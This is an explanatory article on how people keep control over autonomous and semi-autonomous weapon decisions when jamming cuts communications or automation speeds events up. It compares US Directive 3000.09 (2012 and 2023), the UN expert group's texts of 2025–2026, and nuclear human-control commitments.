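# Human control of weapon decisions when communications fail and automation sets the pace

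## What human control of a weapon decision requires

Human control of weapons is the principle that people should decide when to use force and should answer for the result, however much of the work software does. Governments have debated it since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty on particular kinds of arms, because some weapons can now find and strike targets without a crew's help. A related debate concerns nuclear weapons. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), found growing agreement among states that autonomy in weapons must have limits. States agree much less on how and when a person must exercise control. That question is hardest when the link to the weapon fails or events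 move too fast for the person in charge.

Suppose the operator of a small attack drone sees a military truck on a road, checks that nobody else is near it and approves the attack. The drone turns towards the truck. Fifteen seconds later the video freezes because an enemy jammer has blocked the radio link. The drone can still home on the truck with its own camera, and it needs another 45 seconds to arrive. Before it does, the truck may enter a village, a bus may stop beside it, or the soldiers inside may climb out and surrender. The operator's decision was sound when it was made, but the operator can no longer call off the attack if the scene changes. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American munition that circles over an area before diving on its target, could keep pursuing a selected target after losing the data link, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons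 Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

### From sensor to strike

The operator's approval is one step in a chain, and software may carry out most of the others. The chain begins with a sensor, such as a camera, a radar or a radio receiver. People have already influenced the outcome by choosing where to send it. Software then classifies the sensor's data by comparing it with a target profile, a stored set of features such as shape, heat or speed, and attaching a label, in this case "military truck". A person who can see the picture can check the label against it. The software then makes a recommendation by putting the truck on a list, ranking it against other candidates and perhaps proposing a weapon. A person can then ask for another look, or search the picture for things the list leaves out.

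Approval permits the engagement, meaning the use of a weapon against that particular target. Refusing is easiest at this stage because nothing is heading for the target yet. The approval then has to reach the weapon. Boulanin and colleagues note that the delay between a person's decision and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes. The strike is the last stage, when the weapon flies, homes in on the target and detonates. A person can still call it off, but only if the weapon accepts an abort command and the communications link can carry one.

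The decision window runs from the moment a person can first judge a case to the last moment at which the judgement can change the outcome. If the weapon strikes at time *T* and a command needs *d* seconds to take effect, the window closes at *T* − *d*. If the link fails earlier, at time *L*, it closes at *L* − *d*. For example, the operator might first see the truck at 0 seconds, approve the strike at 20 and lose the link at 35, before the drone strikes at 80. With a one-second delay, the jammer moves the end of the window from 79 seconds to 34. A truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 625 metres in the 45 seconds between the loss of the link and the strike.

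### In the loop, on the loop, and the official categories

Military writers sort weapons by the person's place in this chain. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves that attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises the attack. The US Department of Defense uses different terms, which Just Security matches to these roughly as follows. The last column shows what happens if the communications link fails.

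| Person's place | Nearest US category | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Semi-autonomous | No new engagement can start, but one already approved may run on |
| On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon may go on attacking, and nobody can stop it |
| Out of the loop | Autonomous, without supervision | Nothing changes |

Jamming therefore defeats both kinds of live control. A weapon that needs an operator's approval cannot attack new targets while the link is jammed. One that attacks by default, subject only to an operator's veto, will go ahead unless it is programmed to do something else when it loses the link, such as break off or fly home.

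According to *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, governments had no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, and the international debate made wide use of the US definition from 2012. The current version, in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". The 2012 version used "human operator"; the 2023 version drops "human", but its glossary still defines an operator as a person. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only the individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. On its own, it may still find, track and rank potential targets, choose when to fire, and home in on the target.

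Under these definitions, the drone in the example remains semi-autonomous after the link is lost, because the operator chose the truck as its target. The classification does not depend on whether anyone could still change that decision.

The boundary is less clear for groups of targets. Under the Department of Defense's definitions, a particular formation of enemy tanks can be a specific target group, but a model of tank cannot. Just Security gives a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks presumed to have belonged to the formation, it is doubtful that the commander's original choice still applies to them. These definitions may change, because the White House told the department in 2026 to review and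 update the directive within 90 days.

People can also keep more control over a weapon in practice than its design requires. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision on each target. A change of policy or settings could switch the same drone between these two arrangements.

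### Four conditions

None of these labels shows whether the person can do anything useful. To do so, the person must have information independent of the machine's advice, enough time, a working communications channel, and real authority to refuse, all at once.

The operator needs information to check the machine's advice against, such as raw video, a report from a soldier nearby or a map of schools. A box on a screen marked "hostile" cannot serve as a check because it is part of that advice. Some sources are more independent of the machine than others. Video from the camera that fed the classifier can expose a wrong label, but it cannot show what was outside the frame. The operator also needs enough time to understand the scene as well as press a button. The communications link has to carry both the picture to the operator and the command to the weapon.

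Authority is the condition engineers can do least about. A "reject" button gives little control to an operator who must justify every refusal to a superior while approvals pass without question. In their ethical argument, Boulanin and colleagues point out that a person can hold fire out of restraint or mercy even where the law would allow the attack, which helps explain why refusal matters. A weapon that fires whenever sensor data match a profile removes that discretion, unless a supervisor has the time and the means to override it.

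Jamming usually cuts off the operator's commands and information together, because the same radio link carries both. If only the video fails, the operator can still send commands but has to decide whether to abort without seeing what is happening. False signals can be worse than no signal, because they lead the operator to believe that the conditions still hold. The Department of Defense lists jamming, spoofing and degraded communications among the causes of weapon failure, alongside human error and faulty software. A second aircraft could show the operator the bus pulling up beside the truck, but the operator could not stop the attack if the drone were unable to receive an abort command.

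Fast software can leave people too little time to decide whether to fire. Most autonomous weapons now in service defend ships, bases or vehicles against incoming missiles and other projectiles, where the time between detection and firing is too short for a person to act. According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a security news site, requiring human approval in such cases can itself get people killed. Its example is Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, which destroys incoming drones without a person approving each shot; waiting for approval during a mass attack could let more drones through.

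High volume, like speed, can shorten the time available for each decision. The same article describes Avengers, a Ukrainian system that analyses drone and camera feeds and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or one every 50 seconds, day and night. That figure is a maximum and covers identifications, not strikes. The burden on each analyst depends on staffing. Twenty analysts on duty at once would have about 17 minutes for each identification, while a handful would have so little time that they would be close to approving on sight.

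A supervisor has less time to decide than the clock shows, because people who have been watching a machine do its job need time to understand the situation again before they can step in. Researchers call the resulting failures out-of-the-loop control problems. An operator with 30 seconds to act may spend most of them working out why the alarm sounded.

### Automation bias and complacency

Even when people still have information and time, they may not use them. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. It can lead an operator to act on wrong advice, as when the software labels a farm lorry as a military truck and the operator approves although the video shows hay bales. It can also lead an operator to miss what the machine did not flag, as when the software draws no box around a bus and the operator, who is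 looking for boxes, does not notice the bus.

Complacency is a lapse in monitoring. After weeks without a mistake by the system, the operator stops watching the video closely and turns to other tasks. Complacency overlaps with automation bias, since a person who is not looking will also miss an unflagged bus. Some writers merge the two, and Boulanin and colleagues use "automation complacency" as another name for automation bias. Separating them is still useful because the remedies differ. A lighter workload may help an operator who has stopped looking, but it may do little for one who has looked, seen the hay bales and trusted the label anyway.

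Making operators more suspicious does not always help, because those who have experienced many false alarms can come to ignore correct ones, a failure known as under-trust. Control requires operators to adjust their trust to the evidence in each case, and how well they can do this is a question for experiments.

The bias also makes terms such as "in the loop" less informative. If a weapon picks a target and the operator approves it without assessing it, the operator is formally in the loop but adds nothing to the decision. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that such a weapon could in effect be an autonomous one that only appears to be remote-controlled.

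### Nuclear launch and ordinary engagement

The same four conditions apply to nuclear weapons, but the decision is different. Very few people can order a launch, and if they do so under warning of an attack, they mostly have to judge whether the warning is true. In the best-known case, in 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer who received the report, treated it as a false alarm. Kania (2018) recounts in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare* that he reasoned a real American strike would be a massive salvo, not a few missiles. This was independent information in the sense used here, because it came from his understanding of nuclear strategy and not from the sensors. Petrov was deciding what to report up the chain of command, not whether to launch. Kania also describes his judgement as partly a guess,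 so it is weak evidence of how another officer would have acted.

Engagement decisions are frequent and often fall to junior soldiers. Drones account for an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The operator usually has to judge what an object is, who is near it and whether that has changed in the last minute, and rarely whether a war has begun. Because these decisions are frequent, an army can also measure how many errors its analysts catch. If one in a hundred of 12,000 weekly identifications were wrong, there would be 120 errors to catch each week. Nuclear false alarms are too rare to calculate such a rate, and a single uncaught one could start a nuclear war.

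### Limits set before launch

People can also control a weapon before launch by setting limits that need no communications link. A commander can restrict the drone to one type of target, a small area and a few minutes of flight, and can choose a place where civilians are absent or have been warned to stay away. A software fail-safe can make the drone turn back or destroy itself if it exceeds those limits. Control during the attack, by contrast, means that someone watches and can intervene. Boulanin and colleagues divide control into limits on the weapon, limits on its surroundings and human–machine interaction. Only the last depends on a live connection, so they argue that planners who expect jamming need to rely more on the other two.

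Experts disagree about whether that is enough. At the workshop behind their study, one group held that the obstacles are technical, so better weapons will need less control during an attack, and that users who take all feasible precautions in choosing and employing the weapon have done what is required of them. The other group held that the law requires people to make judgements about each attack in its context, whatever the machine can do. Both groups accepted that the minimum includes some control over the weapon, over its surroundings and through human–machine interaction.

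Whether a judgement made in advance stays valid depends on the target. An incoming missile will not become a civilian object on the way, but a bridge may stop being a lawful target when troops no longer use it, and a soldier may surrender at any moment. Boulanin and colleagues therefore think that weapons used against people need live human involvement in all circumstances, while some weapons used against objects may do without it in narrow circumstances. The truck is hard to classify because it is a military object with people inside, and in 45 seconds it can move somewhere the operator never saw. A shorter permitted flight or a tighter boundary would reduce that risk. Requiring the drone to abort its attack whenever the link fails would remove most of it, but would also let the enemy protect its trucks by jamming the link.

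## Rules for conventional weapons and what they say about lost communications

From 2012 to 2023, US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 included a rule for drones that lose contact with their operators. The directive, which also defines autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, required engineers to design semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", they would not select and engage any target or specific target group that an authorised operator had not already selected.

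The rule did not require a weapon to break off an attack on a target the operator had already selected. It also did not cover autonomous weapons, or weapons aboard crewed aircraft and ships.

The Department of Defense placed the rule in a list of weapons that could go through the ordinary purchasing process without special approval, so it was not an absolute ban. A manufacturer could still propose a drone that began choosing its own targets once jammed, but that drone would have fallen outside the list. Three senior officials would have had to approve it before development and again before the forces received it for operational use. When the department amended the directive in 2017, it updated titles and references but did not change the rule.

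### What changed in 2023

The Department of Defense reissued the directive on 25 January 2023, apparently without the sentence on lost communications. It does not appear in the unofficial copy held by AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. According to AGORA, its copies may lack footnotes and tables, but this one includes the paragraph that used to contain the sentence.

That paragraph now has a shorter condition. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review only if it has no mode in which its makers intend it to work as an autonomous weapon. A drone built to find and attack targets on its own once jammed has such a mode, so it still needs senior approval. The old and new versions give much the same result for weapons that behave as their makers intended.

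The two rules differ more on unintended behaviour. The 2012 rule concerned what the weapon would do when the link failed, so its engineers had to deal with that case specifically. The 2023 condition depends on what the makers intend. If jamming exposed a software fault and a drone locked on to a vehicle nobody had chosen, the department would treat this as a failure. It has general requirements to make failures rare and limit their harm, but it no longer singles out the lost link as a case that every semi-autonomous drone must handle.

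Most of those general requirements date from 2012, as does the inclusion of jamming among the causes of failure. Both versions require a weapon to finish its engagements within the time that the commander and operator intended, and otherwise to stop or go back to the operator for input. The 2023 version adds limits on geographic area and on other "environmental and operational constraints". Under the 2012 version, a weapon that could not keep to its time limit had to terminate the engagement or "seek" further input from the operator. The 2023 version replaces "seek" with "obtain". A jammed weapon cannot obtain input, so on a literal reading it now has to stop, whereas the earlier wording would have let it seek input indefinitely. The department may not have had jamming in mind when it changed the word.

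Losing the link does not trigger this duty. If a commander allows a drone to operate for 30 minutes within a ten-kilometre square and a jammer cuts the link after two minutes, the drone can carry on for the other 28, provided it stays inside the square and within any other constraints. The directive sets no maximum time or area, so the protection depends on how narrow the commander's limits are.

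Other changes of wording relaxed the standard slightly. The 2012 version required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected and stayed within their limits, while the 2023 version requires "sufficient confidence" that they will. The department also explained that minimising failures means reducing the risk of unintended engagements to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job, not achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". A designer who wanted every drone to abort on losing contact could not cite that clause in support. However, tests must now reflect enemies who use "realistic and practicable countermeasures", and jamming is an obvious example.

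### Appropriate levels of human judgment

Both versions require designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but neither defines "appropriate". The phrase concerns the use of force as a whole, and officials reviewing a weapon under the 2023 version check that people can exercise judgment in the planned process for using it. A commander might study a valley, confirm that the civilians have left and release a weapon to attack any tank it finds there in the next 20 minutes. That commander would have exercised judgment over the use of force, even if nobody ever sees the individual tanks.

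American policy therefore does not require a human in the loop. It does not always require one on the loop either, because officials may approve an autonomous weapon that nobody supervises once it is active. They must be satisfied that the weapon's design, the training and the forces' plans for using it leave enough room for human judgment at some point.

The approval process is called senior review. Under the 2023 version, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon stays within its time and area limits, that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets,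 that lawyers have reviewed it, and that programmers can correct unwanted behaviour quickly. A modified weapon needs fresh approval if its algorithms, missions, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already reviewed. A version adapted to much heavier jamming might meet that condition.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons without an autonomous mode and autonomous systems that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack. The exemption most relevant to lost communications is for supervised weapons that defend a place or vehicle against sudden or massed attack. In 2012 it covered the defence of crewed installations and platforms. The 2023 version extended it to networked weapons located away from the base they protect, and to weapons defending uncrewed vehicles and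 vessels. Someone supervising the defences of an uncrewed boat needs a link that an enemy can jam, whereas a supervisor aboard a ship may be connected to the gun by a cable.

The directive has no separate rule for a supervised weapon that loses contact with its operator, although its definitions suggest one. An operator-supervised weapon must let operators step in and end engagements "including in the event of a weapon system failure". The department counts jamming as a cause of failure, so a strict reader could conclude that a weapon that keeps firing while cut off from its supervisor does not qualify as supervised and loses the exemption. A more lenient reader would answer that the definition concerns the weapon's design, and that no designer can guarantee a radio link.

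The deputy secretary of defense can also waive senior review in cases of urgent military need. Under the 2012 version, the three reviewing officials could request a waiver, but never of the legal review. Under the 2023 version, any one of four officials can request a waiver, and the waiver clause no longer excludes the legal review, though a separate paragraph still requires the military departments to carry one out. The waiver covers only the senior review and its checklist, so the general policy on human judgment and on limits of time and area still applies. In 2026 the White House ordered an update that could change any of these clauses, and it is unclear whether the department has completed it.

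### The United Nations text of December 2025

Governments have tried to write common rules through the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The GGE's *Rolling text* (2025) records the group's provisionally agreed wording as of 18 December 2025. Its members added the usual diplomatic condition that no part was final until they had agreed on everything.

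The text describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon still counts as one if an operator set its target parameters in advance. The text prohibits using such a weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as international humanitarian law, the law of war, requires. For other such weapons, it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which lets the form of control vary with the situation. For example, a gun defending a warship on the open sea may need less supervision than a drone over a town.

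Unlike the American directive, the text includes a list of ways to provide that control. States should:

- have a person assess the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command;
- limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements the weapon can carry out by itself;
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, including through machine learning during the mission;
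- make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself;
- keep it inside a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

None of these measures mentions communications, but most would still work under jamming because people apply them before launch. The limit on the number of engagements is particularly useful for a weapon out of contact. A weapon limited to two hours and 100 square kilometres could still carry out a long series of attacks on targets that nobody has looked at, whereas a limit of one engagement would stop it after the first.

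The deactivation clause comes closest to a rule for lost links, but its "and/or" would let a state comply by relying only on a radio command to switch the weapon off, which an enemy could jam. A timer inside the weapon would still work. If the clause had said "and", every weapon would need some means of stopping itself. Even then, the text would not specify whether the trigger should be losing the link, reaching the end of the allotted time or reaching the edge of the permitted area.

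The group also asked states to prevent and reduce automation bias "as much as possible", together with bias in data sets. It proposed training and interfaces that operators can understand, but no way to measure whether operators still check the machine's output.

### What changed in September 2026

The group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026, finishing in the early hours of the 5th, and adopted its report by consensus. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), welcomed the report's statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. It objected to several late deletions, which it attributed to pressure from states including Russia and the United States. The final version has no references to design and development or to ethical considerations, and it drops the language on predictability,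 reliability, explainability and traceability.

Predictability matters a great deal for a weapon out of contact, because its operator has to know beforehand what it will do. The chair's draft of July 2026 included a predictability requirement. In August, the ICRC urged states to keep it in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), arguing that the requirement gave practical effect to the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. The December text leaves it out. The ban still applies, but states lost an agreed description of what they should be able to show about a weapon before they use it.

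Much of the final week's argument was about whether people must keep control during an attack. The machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records a debate over a phrase, apparently proposed by Ireland, that would have required people to remain able to put their judgment into effect "throughout the operation of the system". Taken literally, this would have been close to a rule on lost communications, because a person who cannot reach a weapon cannot act on a change of mind. Singapore objected that such a duty contradicts the idea of autonomy and that nobody could apply it to air defence, where threats arrive within seconds.

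The chair's proposal also reordered "human judgement and control" as "control and human judgment". Israel supported the change because the older phrase could suggest that someone must control the weapon continuously. The United Kingdom argued that the controls on a weapon include more than a person's actions, while Portugal held that control must be human. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the draft made clear that people exercise the control.

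The ICRC took a position between the two sides. It agreed that the law does not necessarily require direct human control of the weapon itself, but said the law does require people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, and that the listed measures are the minimum for doing so. Canada denied that the measures were cumulative obligations. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" risked making safeguards optional. The limit on the number of engagements was no longer in the draft, and the ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked for it to be restored. It is unclear whether they succeeded.

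Accounts of the final text differ on its legal scope. Human Rights Watch found that states had narrowed it from all international law to humanitarian law alone. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, summarised the control requirement more broadly, as a means of complying with "international law applicable in armed conflict", according to the transcript of a preparatory meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. His phrase resembles wording that the United States suggested and the United Kingdom supported, and it could leave room for human rights law to apply alongside the law of war.

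### Who wants binding rules

None of these elements is binding. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters article, reports that the United States and Russia favour national guidelines over international law, and that Washington sought flexibility on how people exercise judgment. Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully covers these weapons and that states should choose their own forms of control. It also argued that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm done in war, and wanted the expert group to continue as a forum for discussion.

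Turkey joined the consensus with reservations. Shortly before the report's adoption, its delegate said that the references to control create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey also understood the text to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand. On that reading, a weapon could keep operating after losing its communications link as long as it stayed within those parameters. Turkey opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding treaty.

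By September, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported negotiations on one, including 70 of the convention's 128 members. Austria told the preparatory meeting that the agreed text fell well below its expectations but was good enough to negotiate from. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign organisations called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

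The ICRC also wanted negotiations, and it proposed two additions that would matter when a link fails. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The other would limit the targets of the remaining weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. The ICRC's reason is that other objects can change status, as when a bus that carried soldiers goes back to carrying civilians, perhaps after the operator has approved the strike. A tank is much less likely to become a protected civilian object, so a judgment made before the link failed would be more likely to remain valid. The ICRC pointed out that earlier drafts had included such a limit, for example in the December text's reference to military objects, but the July draft had dropped it.

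Support for negotiations is widespread outside the convention too. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'* reports that in October 2026, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine states, including China, abstained. General Assembly votes do not decide what happens under the convention, where any member can block an agreement. For example, Russia objected to the participation of observers on 16 November, the first day of the Review Conference, which members hold every five years, and the conference could not adopt its agenda that day.

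On 21 November the conference agreed on a two-year mandate. The expert group will develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol, Anews reported. The mandate does not commit states to one. The Associated Press reported in *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, carried by WFTV, that the agreed task is to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said that some delegations had refused the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity. The convention still works by consensus, so a binding rule on lost links could be adopted only if the states that voted against negotiating any treaty did not block it.

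### A jammed drone and two columns of tanks

Suppose an operator is flying a drone with four guided missiles. At 10:00 the operator selects a column of six enemy tanks on a road and authorises an attack. A minute later a jammer cuts the link. At 10:05, before the drone has fired, its camera detects another six tanks, about three kilometres from where the operator last saw the selected column. Nobody on the operator's side has examined the new column.

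The texts lead to the following results. All of them assume that the attack otherwise complies with the law of war.

| Text | The selected column | The new column |
|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2012 | The drone may attack within the intended time | A semi-autonomous drone must not attack |
| US directive, 2023 | The drone may attack within the intended time and area | A semi-autonomous drone has no authority to attack; an approved autonomous one may, within its limits |
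| UN text, December 2025 | No clause stops the attack because the link has failed | The drone may attack within preset limits, including the number of engagements |
| UN elements, September 2026 | No known rule stops the attack because the link has failed | No outright ban; the requirement of control and human judgment applies |

The 2012 directive gives the clearest answer on the new column, although the answer depends on the type of drone. Its lost-communications rule covered only weapons on or integrated with unmanned platforms. A drone that carries missiles is plainly such a platform, but one that dives on its target and explodes might count as a munition instead. The department could also approve an autonomous drone through senior review, in which case the rule would not apply to it.

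Under the 2023 version, a semi-autonomous drone may not attack the new column because the operator never selected it. A unit in the field cannot simply switch on an autonomous mode, because commanders need specific approval to use or modify a weapon that way. If the drone attacked the new column by mistake, the department would class the strike as an unintended engagement. If senior officials had approved the drone as an autonomous weapon, it could attack the new column until it reached its time limit or the edge of its area. It would then have to stop, because no operator could authorise it to continue.

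The American definitions also allow some uncertainty about which tanks a missile hits. Certain homing missiles count as semi-autonomous even though they find their targets after launch. Crews must follow procedures that maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in the missile's search area when its seeker switches on. If the new column drove into that area after the drone launched the missile, the missile might hit the wrong tanks and would still count as semi-autonomous.

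The December 2025 text would not forbid the drone from attacking the new column merely because it had no communications link. Whether it could attack would depend on the limits the commander had set beforehand. If the permitted targets were "tanks" within a 50-square-kilometre area for an hour, the new column would qualify. If the commander had permitted only one engagement, the drone could not attack both columns. And if headquarters learned at 10:06 that friendly soldiers had captured the new tanks and were driving them, a radio command to deactivate the drone would not reach it, but a timer set to expire at 10:05 would have prevented the attack.

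In September 2026, in the transcript that also contains Turkey's statement, the chair recorded that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. The selected column fits this description. The new one does not, because the drone would be choosing it from the general class of tanks. Attacking it would therefore make the drone a lethal autonomous weapon system, though that classification does not ban it. The chair also said that the category depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A drone able to choose tanks for itself might therefore fall into the category even while it attacks the column its operator selected. The American directive could class the same drone as semi-autonomous, because its definition depends on intention.

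The ICRC's proposed limits would not rule out attacking the new column either, since tanks are military by nature. They would forbid the drone from targeting the crews after they climbed out. Like the other texts, they assume that the drone can recognise its permitted targets, but the two columns may be hard to tell apart. If the columns drove towards each other, each at 20 kilometres an hour, they would be about 1.7 kilometres apart at 10:05 and would meet between two and three minutes later. By 10:08 all twelve tanks could be on the same stretch of road, and a camera that recognises tanks by their shape could not pick out the six that the operator chose.

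## Nuclear commitments, launch procedures and the minutes available

At least five of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly accepted that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France did so together in 2022, China in 2024 and India in October 2026. Their commitments are much shorter than the rules for conventional weapons, and they differ mainly in how many of the steps around the decision they cover. A president facing a reported attack depends on satellites and radars to detect it, on officers to judge whether the report is true, and on a communications network to carry any order to the crews. A government could leave the decision to a person and still use software for much of that work.

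### What governments have promised

In a joint paper for the 2022 conference on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the three Western governments promised to keep people in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. "Informing" covers warning and assessment, and "executing" covers transmission and launch. The promise therefore applies to every stage, but only to actions that the three governments themselves consider critical. It might not cover a program that sorts satellite data early on, even if the program's output affects what the president is told.

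The promise by the United States and China is narrower. On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", but did not mention warning or transmission. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, interviewed for War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), call China's agreement a valuable first step. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation with the former White House arms control official Pranay Vaddi, treats it as only a starting point. In a Foreign Affairs analysis relayed in Dnes.bg's *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?*, Erin Dumbacher wants people to control early warning as well, because a leader who keeps control of the decision can still act on a faked video or on a pattern that software has wrongly found in intelligence data.

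Congress dealt with a different part of the chain in section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025, which states a policy that artificial intelligence should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The safeguards it lists are the working of the weapons, the checking of messages from command authorities, and the requirement that people take positive action to carry out a president's decision. The list clearly covers transmission and launch but does not include early warning.

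The broadest text is UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, adopted on 1 December 2025. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. The resolution, which is not binding, passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine opponents, although the preamble quotes a promise Britain and France made in 2022. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

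| Commitment | Decision to launch | Warning and assessment | Transmission and launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Covered | Covered where "critical" | Covered where "critical" |
| United States and China, 2024 | Covered | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| US section 1638, 2024 | Covers how people carry it out | Not mentioned | Covered |
| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Covered | Not named, though many experts count it as part of command and control | Covered |

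Governments added little to these commitments in 2026. The NPT review conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) criticises the conference for failing to address the link between AI and nuclear weapons. On 19 October India told a UN meeting that the decision to use nuclear weapons "should be taken by humans", as News India Times reported in *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Like the statement by Biden and Xi, India's covers only the decision.

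A month later Donald Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen. Their governments had been seeking an agreement there on human control of nuclear decisions, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed in Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*. The leaders repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no date for it and announced no arms-control commitments, Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. On 4 December the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons, called for human control and named early-warning systems among the dangers. All nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the meeting, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all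 weapons*.

### Why outsiders cannot check

None of these commitments provides for inspection. Satellite photographs of a missile silo cannot show whether an officer or a program produced the warning that reached a bunker. An inspector who watched an exercise would learn how the system worked that day, but engineers could change it with a software update the next day.

Hardware is easier to inspect than software. Pravda.Ru describes proposals to physically separate launch systems from the networks that run analytical software. Data would pass through a data diode, which lets it travel only one way, and a person would have to receive it. Launch would also depend on mechanical locks with two keys. An inspector could check a cable or a lock without reading secret code, but governments would have to open some of their most closely guarded sites. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear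 Command* (2026) argues for agreements that turn the political principle into operational safeguards. The General Assembly asked only for voluntary reports, "without prejudice to national security".

Public statements give a rough idea of how the United States uses AI in its nuclear forces. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs those forces, called AI "integral" to its mission because it helps staff interpret large streams of data (quoted in Daryl Kimball, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Arms Control Association, 2026). Scharre and Depp, by contrast, think that nuclear uses are getting less priority than planning, intelligence and office work, although the Pentagon is bringing AI into the cybersecurity of nuclear command. Both descriptions could be accurate, since Strategic Command can use AI to analyse a great deal of data without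 giving software a part in a launch, but outsiders cannot tell where it draws the line between the two.

### Never without an order, always with one

A nuclear command system must ensure that crews never use a weapon without a valid order and can always use it when one comes. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the always/never dilemma. Locks, codes and extra approvals reduce the chance of an unauthorised launch, but each adds something that a launch would depend on and an enemy's first strike could destroy, such as the only person who knows the code.

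The two demands can coexist while communications work, because the crew waits and the leader can reach it at any time. They conflict when the link is lost, because a crew in a bunker may be unable to tell a broken cable from a destroyed capital. If the crew waits when it hears nothing, an enemy can prevent retaliation by cutting the link, but if it takes silence as permission to launch, a broken cable could start a war.

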